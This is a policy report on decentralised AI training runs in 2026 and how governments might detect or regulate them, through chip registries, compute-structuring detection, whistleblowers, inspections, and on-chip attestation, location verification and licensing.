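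The figure for 10,000 nodes is little more than a guess. The largest network that Charles and colleagues tested had eight nodes, and the figure depends heavily on which formula is used to extrapolate. One formula, fitted to all their data at once, implies a factor of about 1.6 for eight nodes and 9 for 10,000. They tried several others, some of which better predicted the loss of a larger model, and left open which is right. The little evidence from larger networks isn't encouraging, since both DiLoCo and SparseLoCo did clearly worse with 32 nodes than with eight.

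However, the penalty depends on how many copies of the model are training separately, which may be far fewer than the number of machines. If pipeline parallelism spread each copy over 16 machines, 10,000 machines would hold only 625 copies, and Epoch AI's method would give a penalty factor of 3.5 instead of 6. The pipeline itself would also slow training somewhat.

### What happened in 2026

Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, still appears to be the largest completed decentralised training run. It used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which finished about 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than frontier training compute. No larger decentralised run seems to have been completed in the rest of 2026. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs now use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the gap between them and the largest decentralised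 run has widened from about 1,000-fold to 5,000-fold.

When Covenant-72B came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar point in *ImportAI 449* (2026). He compared its roughly 160 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands behind a modern frontier model, and judged it "a long way from the frontier". Cost makes the gap look even harder to close. According to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, a node of the kind Covenant-72B needed costs about $50 an hour to rent. At the reported speed, the run took about 80 days of computing, so 20 nodes would have cost roughly $2 million. A frontier-sized run at the same price per operation would cost about $10 billion.

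The most ambitious plan of the year came from the same blockchain, Bittensor. Covenant AI left the network in April after a dispute in which its founder accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the supposedly decentralised network. Steeves rebuilt the project under the name Teutonic and promised to "train 1 Trillion", a model with a trillion weights, the trade site TAO Daily reported. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* gave the date as mid-to-late May 2026. The project released a much smaller model in August. Its download page, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, lists 8.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the number promised.

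Teutonic-I is still interesting because its contributors trained separately. Each one downloaded the best model so far, trained it privately with any data and hardware they liked, and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best only if it predicted a fresh sample of text measurably better. Over 70 days, challengers won 203 of 2,163 such contests. This method avoids both the bandwidth problem and the penalty for many nodes, since nobody has to combine updates. But the work behind the other 1,960 challenges added nothing to the model. Each contributor also needs enough hardware to train the whole model, so this method is unlikely to reach a trillion weights.

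Teutonic-I did surprisingly well, scoring 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, a model eight times its size. Some of this difference may be due to better data or to test questions in the training text. Dendrite Holdings doesn't identify the datasets or say whether anyone checked them for test questions. The total compute is also unknown. Contributors didn't have to report how much they used, so a regulator would have had no figure to compare with a compute threshold.

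Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, had a larger model than Covenant-72B, with 100 billion weights split into 16 stages, but used less than a five-hundredth of the compute (about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP). The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. Its 48 chips were in five American data centres and outsiders couldn't yet contribute, so the training was distributed rather than decentralised. Cruz reports that it ran at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one place, which is an achievement for a model of this size. But the network processed only about 9,000 tokens per second. A model this large is usually trained on around two trillion tokens, which would have taken about seven years at that speed.

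Even small organisations with ordinary clusters can do much more. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that the Marin project, which has a staff of ten, began in August. The model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, and Marin planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. This would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Marin publishes its data, methods and progress, so it is about as open as the volunteer projects, but it also has an identifiable team that people can contact with questions about safety.

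### Companies that train across their own sites

Companies with several data centres can use the same methods on a far larger scale. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo divides a training run among groups of chips, called learners, which may be in different regions. Unlike the nodes in the original DiLoCo, the learners never wait for one another, so if one fails, the rest continue. A central program, the synchroniser, collects updates from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the combined result.

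This makes a run much less fragile. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer if each broke down once a year on average. Eight learners still spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can shrink to exclude failed chips. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, so the result for a million is a prediction. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a real test in which Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links that carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is 30 to 80 times a typical household upload speed, but data centres can often get it from existing internet connections.

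The method also lets a company combine chips of different ages and use spare ones until they are needed elsewhere. Volunteer networks need the same abilities, and they could adopt this method as they did the original DiLoCo.

For regulators, the important difference is ownership. Google owns the chips, runs the synchroniser and chooses the data, so it has the same duties as if it had trained the model in one building. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports research finding that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even across many sites. It also argues that anyone who spread a run over many small sites would have to lay a conspicuous amount of fibre-optic cable between them. Google's test weakens the cable argument because it needed no new network. The ownership argument still holds because better methods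 don't reduce the number of chips a frontier run requires.

### What volunteers can build, and when

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 after almost three years, but the delay is longer when measured by compute alone. A 5,000-fold gap equals more than five years of frontier growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. If decentralised runs also grew fivefold a year from now on, they would reach GPT-4's compute around the end of the decade, six or seven years after its release in 2023. The resulting model would probably be better than GPT-4, since training methods keep improving. For the same reason, Epoch AI expects decentralised models not to fall very far behind in capability.

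The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times the total for Covenant-72B. A decentralised run could cross that threshold in about two years if training compute grows fivefold a year. Until then, the largest volunteer-trained models will stay below it, as will many models from ordinary companies.

Joining a volunteer run makes little sense today, though, for someone who wants a capable model without supervision, because downloading an existing model and removing its safeguards takes far less compute than training a new one. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone has been able to download since the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, seven times as much as Covenant-72B. Training from scratch on a volunteer network would matter much more if companies stopped releasing strong models, because it would then determine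 how capable a model people could get outside those companies' control.

The two routes can also be combined. In INTELLECT-2, a permissionless network used reinforcement learning to improve a company's open-weight model. *Transformer* identifies this kind of training as the development most likely to make decentralised runs a problem for governments. Such a network starts with the capabilities the model gained from the company's own training, so forecasts based on the network's size underestimate what it could produce.

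## Can authorities find a training run that is spread over many sites?

Authorities can usually find a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, but they would struggle to find a site with a hundred, and a training run could use many sites of that size. Volunteer networks such as those behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are easy to find because they recruit in public. A developer who bought chips, spread them over many small sites and told nobody would be hard to find. This case is hypothetical for now, since training in one place is cheaper and few laws give anyone a reason to hide. Governments would need to know who holds the chips to find such a developer, because watching buildings would not be enough.

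### How the signals fade as sites shrink

Analysts recognise a large AI site mainly by its cooling equipment and power supply, and both look more ordinary at smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Similar buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of that size |
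| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 100 H100-equivalents is harder to spot, because it fits into a 12-metre container and 43% of American commercial buildings have air-conditioning units like the ones it needs. Small sites are also harder to detect with infrared cameras. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site with few chips gives off little heat.

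The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can detect on this single test. They note that intelligence agencies may do better, but their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if someone tried to hide them.

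Electricity records offer a partly independent check. Most buildings use less power at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount at all hours. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so a constant load of 10 megawatts can help an inspector decide where to look but can't confirm that a site is used for AI. At 0.1 megawatts there are too many candidates to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size, which excludes other kinds of buildings with similar loads. Inspectors also need the utility's records, which a hostile state would not let it hand over.

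Sales records can help investigators trace AI chips regardless of the size of the building that houses them. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (in H100-equivalents), Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Even a complete list of owners would not show where the chips are.

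*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres. It points out that about 500 existing data centres have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so part of a distributed run could take place in one without any new construction. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a site with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s would need only about one megawatt in five years, and would look like a hospital from above.

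### Compute structuring, and what a cloud provider sees

A developer can also rent chips. This leaves a record with the cloud provider, but the developer may try to keep each part of it unremarkable. One way is compute structuring, which means splitting a large job into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare it to breaking up a large bank deposit so that no single payment triggers a report. The parts may run one after another or at the same time, and may be spread across several accounts or providers. The developer might also try to disguise training as another kind of work.

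Cloud providers know which chips a customer has reserved and for how long, because they bill for them. Multiplying the chips' speed by the time gives an upper limit on the job's total operations. Providers also measure energy use and data traffic, and some record how busy each chip is. They don't collect the customer's code, data or training settings, which would violate the customer's privacy. A provider can therefore see that a job resembles training, but not what the model is learning or whether the job is part of a larger training run.

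Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect a training run that has been split into several jobs. The provider first compares three figures for each job with cut-off values: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. It classes the job as training if all three are high, and as possible training if only one or two are. It then adds up the operations in each customer's suspicious jobs, whether they ran in sequence or in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. Suppose the legal threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer runs six jobs of 2 × 10²⁵ in a row. Each job is below the threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so an inspector would investigate. Disguising the jobs doesn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs.

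The argument is convincing for a run split into a few large parts but weaker for one split into many small parts, because the method only adds up jobs that already look suspicious. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a first cut-off of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Each Covenant-72B node was a single server with no fast links to other servers, and a node that took part in the whole run would have done about 3 × 10²² FLOP. A provider would have classed this as ordinary work and left it out of the sum. Covenant-72B was far too small to break a 10²⁶ rule, but the same gap would exist in a bigger network of equally small nodes. Regulators could lower the cut-off, but providers would then flag many more customers who are simulating the weather or rendering films.

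The method also relies on the parallel parts exchanging enough data to be noticed. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave enough to notice, and that their approach fails only if the parts exchange almost nothing. The Covenant-72B training run cut its uploads about 4,400-fold, but at the speed Lidin and colleagues reported, each node still uploaded about 140 GB and downloaded about 2.5 TB a day. A provider would certainly have a record of this traffic, but busy websites move as much. To recognise it as part of a training run, the provider would need to compare it with records from other providers. Seferis and Fist assume that providers will share these records and that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, but neither assumption covers a developer who owns the chips.

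### MIRI's rule for small clusters

The strictest proposal for owned chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility.

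The limit of 16 follows from the training limits. At half their rated speed for 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴. Few individuals would exceed the limit by accident, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters this small would be difficult to find, and say they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

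The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job over a network. It has therefore banned runs spread over many small sites from the start. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the rule would be hard to enforce, because the owner of one small node could deny that it was part of anything larger.

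*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), also from MIRI, estimates that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed thresholds with unregistered hardware. The estimated cost ranges from under $2 million at 10²⁴ FLOP to $3.8 billion at 10²⁶ FLOP.

These figures come from a simulator that, as Rahman acknowledges, extrapolates far beyond tested scales. The experiments behind its main formulas used models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 separately trained copies. The estimates cover models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain, especially above 10²⁶. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough good training text and is willing to wait up to two years.

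A distributed run can also pass a threshold without producing a model that deserves the scrutiny. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned data-centre run of about 2 × 10²⁵. The small nodes limit the model's size, so much of the compute goes into training a model too small to make good use of it.

### Why a memory limit helps

Rahman proposes a second limit, on memory. The original rule was based only on speed, and some chips have far more memory for their speed than an H100. A node could stay below 16 H100-equivalents in speed and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. In the simplest form of distributed training, each node holds a full copy of the model, so the extra memory would allow a much larger model. MIRI's amended rule covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Each H100 has 80 GB, so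 the memory limit is 1,280 GB.

By Rahman's figures, training takes roughly 14 bytes of memory per weight, so a node with 1,280 GB can hold a model of about 91 billion weights. Under the old rule, the largest possible model had about 240 billion. A developer who wants the same quality as before must either train the smaller model on much more text, with diminishing returns, or split each copy over several nodes in a pipeline, which loses some accuracy because the nodes have to compress the signals they exchange.

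Either way, Rahman estimates that the developer needs about five times as many nodes for the same quality, and that a 10²⁵ run costs about 50% more. The cost rises less than the number of nodes because each node is smaller. To meet the limit, the developer would have to remove about two-thirds of the chips from a node full of high-memory chips, so five of the smaller nodes cost about as much as one and a half of the original ones.

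The higher price alone would hardly deter a well-funded developer, since a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly $46 million instead of $31 million. The extra sites matter more because each one needs equipment, a lease and someone to maintain it.

How the memory limit affects people who are not training in secret depends on its wording. Rahman's version counts only high-bandwidth memory, the fast type in data-centre chips, and would exempt workstations, standard eight-chip H100 servers and film studios that render on graphics cards. The amended treaty text says "accelerator memory", which could include the ordinary memory on gaming cards. In that case, a studio with 41 cards of 32 GB each would have to register.

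### What could expose a hidden network

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of these measures against a hidden training run.

| Measure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
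| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry records who holds each chip, and owners update it when they sell, move or scrap one. Registries are well suited to catching distributed training because it needs more chips than training in a data centre, so the developer has to keep more of them off the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about tracking new chips, since only a few factories make them. Chips that people already own are much harder to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

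The registry in the draft treaty is narrower than the one that Rahman rates. It lists clusters above the limit, with the location and serial numbers of their chips. Each government must update its list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips. Smaller groups of chips, which a distributed run would use, stay off the list, although governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales. Rahman's high rating also assumes that most chips can report their location, which current chips can't do.

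The burden is also heavier than "low" for some owners. Under the draft, a university with 50 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't find this too onerous because cloud customers already work that way. Some tracking may arrive without a treaty. An American defence bill published on 8 December 2026 would make businesses track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The bill is meant to stop smuggling and would not require anyone to report a training run.

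**Whistleblowers.** A small staff can run a single data centre in secret, but a network of hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. If each worker independently had a 1% chance of reporting the run in a given year, a two-year run with 20 workers would have about a one-in-three chance of discovery. With 500 workers, discovery would be almost certain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also predicts that whistleblower programmes would work when developers split their chips into small clusters.

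The closest thing to such a programme is the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would reward people who report illegal exports. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, announced that the Senate had passed it unanimously and sent it to the House. Informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects. They could report anonymously but might have to give their names to claim the money. Officials would have 60 days to judge whether a report was credible. An employer who dismissed an informant might have to reinstate them and pay double the lost wages.

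The act wouldn't cover a secret training run on chips that stayed in the United States, because nobody would have exported them. The reward also depends on the government collecting a fine, which may be difficult if the smuggler is abroad. Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training. It would place little burden on innocent people. The act already has some protection against false reports, since informants must submit their information under penalty of perjury to receive an award, and officials can bar people who repeatedly make baseless claims.

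MIRI researchers disagree about where whistleblowers help most. Rahman gives them a low rating for detecting state projects, because one country's whistleblower programme can't easily reach workers inside another country's secret project. Scher and colleagues rate them as less reliable for domestic searches but very useful for checking on other states, because even a secretive state project employs many people and foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about it. Their proposed treaty would offer asylum to informants and their families. That might persuade some people to speak, but they would still have to get out of the country.

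**Challenge inspections** are short-notice visits to sites that inspectors suspect. Under a treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year of their nuclear forces. Rahman notes that one node in a hidden training run might hold evidence about the rest of the network. But some newer training methods keep working when nodes drop out, so inspectors would have to visit many sites at once.

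The draft treaty makes it almost impossible for international inspectors to find a training run spread over many sites. It allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and both the United States and China would have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. National police could search more widely at home if their government wanted to find the network. Innocent owners would have to let inspectors into places where they keep trade secrets, though the draft tries to protect them by restricting what inspectors may report.

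**Financial intelligence.** Banks and tax authorities already look for payments split up to avoid attention, and they could do the same for purchases of chips, servers and space. Rahman recommends this but gives it no rating. It should work well against a private company that spends billions, and poorly at the bottom of the range, where a purchase of under $2 million looks like any other business's server purchase. Audits would also burden legitimate buyers, though probably fewer of them than a general registry would.

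Governments could make distributed training more expensive by slowing internet connections, but a developer with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at each site can easily pay for a better connection. To prevent that, governments would have to slow everyone's internet far below current speeds. Monitoring traffic would be less drastic but nearly useless, because encryption hides everything except the volume and destination. Rahman estimates that a node in a run above 10²⁵ FLOP could use less than 40 Mbps, which is within the average American connection's upload speed of 57 Mbps and download speed of 310 Mbps. Traffic is more informative to a cloud provider, which also knows that the customer is running AI chips at full speed.

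### Would these measures restore oversight?

Rahman concludes that a combination of these measures would let governments monitor distributed training again, and MIRI's post calls it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. These claims are plausible for a large private project in a world that has already adopted the treaty, but doubtful in most other cases.

The conclusion depends on nearly complete records. If a registry covered 99% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, about 200,000 would be missing. At the prices Rahman uses, an H100 costs about $50,000 with its share of servers and networking, so the missing chips would be worth around $10 billion, more than twice the estimated cost of a 10²⁶ run. The registry would not prevent such a run by itself, although the missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and a developer who tried to collect them would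 risk meeting an informant or an undercover agent.

Most of the other measures also work better against large runs than small ones. MIRI's post argues that a network could not stay secret because it would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. Rahman's later paper puts the number at hundreds or thousands for a frontier-scale model, and a run that costs under $2 million would need far fewer people. Such a run would break the treaty's ban at 10²⁴ but would largely fall outside current laws, whose thresholds are higher. None of the six measures rates above medium against states. The treaty may also never exist, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

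In 2025, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that fears about scattered training were overstated. Two measures could address the problem without a treaty or a registry of small clusters. Only about a dozen companies can train a frontier model, so a government could track their chip purchases. Cloud providers also know who their largest customers are, and an information-sharing programme could catch anyone who split a training run across several providers.

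Rahman's figures don't really contradict this view, because they cover smaller training runs. Heim and Pilz were discussing the frontier, where the largest runs now probably use more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Rahman's most expensive case is a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would already cost $3.8 billion. For anyone who mainly worries about the most capable models, tracking a dozen companies is still enough.

It is not enough if the concern is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help build a weapon. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. In Rahman's estimates, the cost of training it secretly would then fall from $3.8 billion to $31 million, which thousands of companies could afford. This is a strong reason to start keeping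 chip records early, since officials can't easily reconstruct years of sales afterwards.

None of this fits the volunteer networks very well. Rahman's hypothetical developer buys data-centre chips in bulk and hides them, while most Pluralis-8B nodes used gaming or workstation cards, which their owners had no reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, and the draft treaty would never register single chips. The treaty would still apply to the network as a whole. Pluralis-8B used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, three times the level that requires approval, and its cards had the combined speed of about 40 H100s while working on one job. The draft would therefore count them as a single cluster that belongs in a monitored facility, even though they were in many places. An official could have discovered the run by applying to join it. Enforcing the rule would have been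 easy as long as Pluralis controlled admission, but in a network without such a company, the official would have to approach the owners one by one.

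## Can chips enforce rules on their owners?

Chips can't yet stop their owners from breaking a rule, but some recent data-centre chips can prove which software they are running and show roughly where they are. No AI chip on sale needs a regulator's permit to keep working. Built-in functions are attractive for scattered networks because they would work in a garage as well as in a data centre, and officials wouldn't have to approach owners one by one. But most volunteers' graphics cards lack these functions, and someone who keeps a card at home can tamper with it unseen.

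| Function | What it provides | Status in December 2026 | With small, mixed and often offline nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Proof that certain software is running on a certain chip | On sale in recent data-centre chips | Works for each node separately, if its chip has the feature |
| Location verification | A limit on the chip's distance from a known server | In use on some Nvidia data-centre chips | Needs the chip to be online, and is imprecise over home connections |
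| Offline licensing | A chip that stops or slows down without a new permit | Proposal | Would suit them, but needs new chips |
| Workload verification | Evidence that a declared job is what the owner claims | In use at cloud companies in a simple form; stricter forms are prototypes or proposals | Difficult, because nobody may hold all the records |

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a distant party, the verifier, check which software a chip is running without relying on the owner's word. The verifier could be a regulator, a customer or another node. As Ansari explains, Nvidia's H100 already has the main ingredients, which are a secret key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture and a start-up process that checks the signature on the chip's basic control software. A check works like this:

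1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and certifies a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to recognise the chip's signature, but only the chip can produce that signature.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of its software. A hash is a short number that works like a fingerprint, since even a tiny change to the software gives a different one. Engineers call this step measurement.
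3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the hash and the random number into a report and signs it with the secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, makes sure that the report contains the new random number, and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

An old report would contain an old random number, so the owner can't use one to hide a later change.

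A chip's report proves that the chip was running specific software when it replied. It doesn't prove that the software is being used for a harmless purpose, because the same training program can process either novels or papers about dangerous viruses. It also doesn't prove that no other chips are in use, because an owner with a hundred chips could submit reports from only ten.

The proof could be more useful if the whole job ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or change. A developer could then prove things about the job without revealing the model or the data. Ansari's examples are that a safety test produced a particular result, that the training data left out a prohibited dataset, and that total compute stayed below a threshold. This would suit decentralised training well, because nobody would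 have to trust the computer owners. But he concludes that the technology still needs research before regulators could use it on AI chips. In April 2026 he reported that Nvidia's version couldn't yet protect a job that ran on several chips together, although the company had indicated that a later generation would. That limit would matter for a run like Covenant-72B, in which each node had at least eight chips.

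Researchers have repeatedly published attacks that defeat trusted execution environments. Manufacturers such as Intel and AMD have fixed some of the flaws, but say their products are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access to the machine. That position is reasonable when the customer is a bank renting a server in a guarded building, but less helpful in a volunteer network, where the rule is meant to bind the person with physical access.

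Attestation can work on small nodes because each chip signs its own report, and a node that has been offline can do so when it returns. Mixed hardware makes verification harder because each type of chip needs its own list of approved software. The bigger problem is that many nodes can't take part because their chips lack trusted execution environments. The B200s that Covenant-72B's organisers expected are recent data-centre chips that have them, but most nodes in the Pluralis-8B run had gaming cards, which don't.

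Attestation also works only if the verifier can withhold something from owners who refuse. A cloud company could withhold an account, and a network could withhold membership or payment. If a regulator simply asked the owners of home computers for signed reports, most would probably ignore the request.

### Location verification

Location verification uses the same kind of signed reply, but the verifier also measures how long the reply takes to arrive. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, favours this method over GPS because it is harder to fake, though much less precise. GPS signals are also too weak to get through data centre walls.

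Suppose a server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and signing also take time. If part of the signal went by radio, which travels 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be up to 1,500 km away. Southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there in either case. Using more servers narrows the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

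Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the limit. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km). In most places, that is enough to identify which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish between neighbouring data centres. The method also assumes that the key is still inside the chip, and a well-resourced opponent might be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

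In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET researchers compared timed signals with GPS, inventory software, estimates based on network connections, and inspections in person, by post and by video. They found that only timed signals and in-person inspections met all four of their criteria, which were being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

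Estimates of the cost vary. Ansari cites one of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, 450,000 chips would be worth $13.5 billion.

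Nvidia already has a working tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional way for customers to monitor their chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The tool combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It remains optional for everyone else. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no date for the change and didn't say what would happen to companies that refused.

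Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. If all of them are recent models, each equal to a little over two H100s, they make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute. Rahman's registry with location checks would need far wider coverage.

The method works less well for volunteers. If a home connection added 15 milliseconds of delay, the upper limit on the chip's distance would grow by 1,500 km, making it too imprecise to place the chip in one country. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply, so the verifier can't tell whether its owner is on holiday or has sold it abroad. A rule could allow owners several months between replies, but that would also give smugglers several months before anyone noticed.

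A location check also reveals little about a volunteer network, because a hundred volunteers in a hundred permitted places would all pass. It would be more useful against a developer who secretly spread chips over many sites. If 5,000 chips bought by one company responded from 300 towns, an official would have good reason to investigate.

### Offline licensing

Offline licensing would make a chip stop working, or work very slowly, unless its owner regularly obtained a new permit. The owner could load the permit from a file, so the chip itself wouldn't need an internet connection. Ansari describes a design by the engineer James Petrie, which would work roughly like this:

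1. The manufacturer builds the regulator's public key permanently into the chip.
2. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the regulator with a request for a permit.
3. If the regulator agrees, it signs a permit that contains the random number and an allowance of computing work.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number, and adds the allowance to its balance.
5. The balance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

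For example, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would use up an allowance of 10²¹ operations in about 12 days at full speed. The random number prevents the owner from reusing a permit.

In Petrie's design, up to 10,000 small security blocks would each control a piece of essential circuitry on the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Disabling them all would be hard because there are so many, but they would be exposed across the surface of the chip. An alternative design puts the checks in one separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. That processor is easier to protect, but all the checks then depend on it, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

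Nobody has built either design into an AI chip. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra features of a processor they already own, is a commercial precedent. The research organisation RAND has studied a version that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping it. Ansari cites an estimate that widespread use of such features would take five and a half to eight years even if chip makers began work today.

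Of the four functions, this one would best suit scattered nodes. Each chip would enforce its own limit, however small the site and whether or not anyone was in charge of the network. Enforcement would also work through long periods offline if the permit counted operations rather than days. A permit that expired on a set date would also need a clock that the owner couldn't reset.

But a permit applies to a chip rather than a project, which is usually the regulator's concern, so an owner with a valid permit could join any training run. Lower allowances wouldn't solve this. A Covenant-72B node that took part in the whole run would have done about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP on each of its eight chips, and an ordinary business that used the same chips steadily for three months would do at least as much. The regulator would therefore have to find out what the last allowance was used for before granting another,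 which means combining licensing with attestation or with a check on the job itself.

Another proposal would limit how fast chips can exchange data outside an approved group. It is meant to stop owners from linking many chips into a large cluster, but it wouldn't hinder a decentralised run. Ansari mentions a limit of 1 GB (8,000 megabits) per second, and Covenant-72B's organisers assumed an upload speed of about a seventieth of that. Such a limit might even encourage developers to adopt decentralised methods, because those would still work.

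### Workload verification

With workload verification, the owner declares what a job is, and a verifier checks the declaration against records or network traffic. Cloud companies can already do a simple version. Ansari cites classifiers that used technical records of this kind to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. A job declared as inference, for example, should receive short questions and send back short answers, so the many gigabytes that a Covenant-72B node exchanged in every round would be hard to explain.

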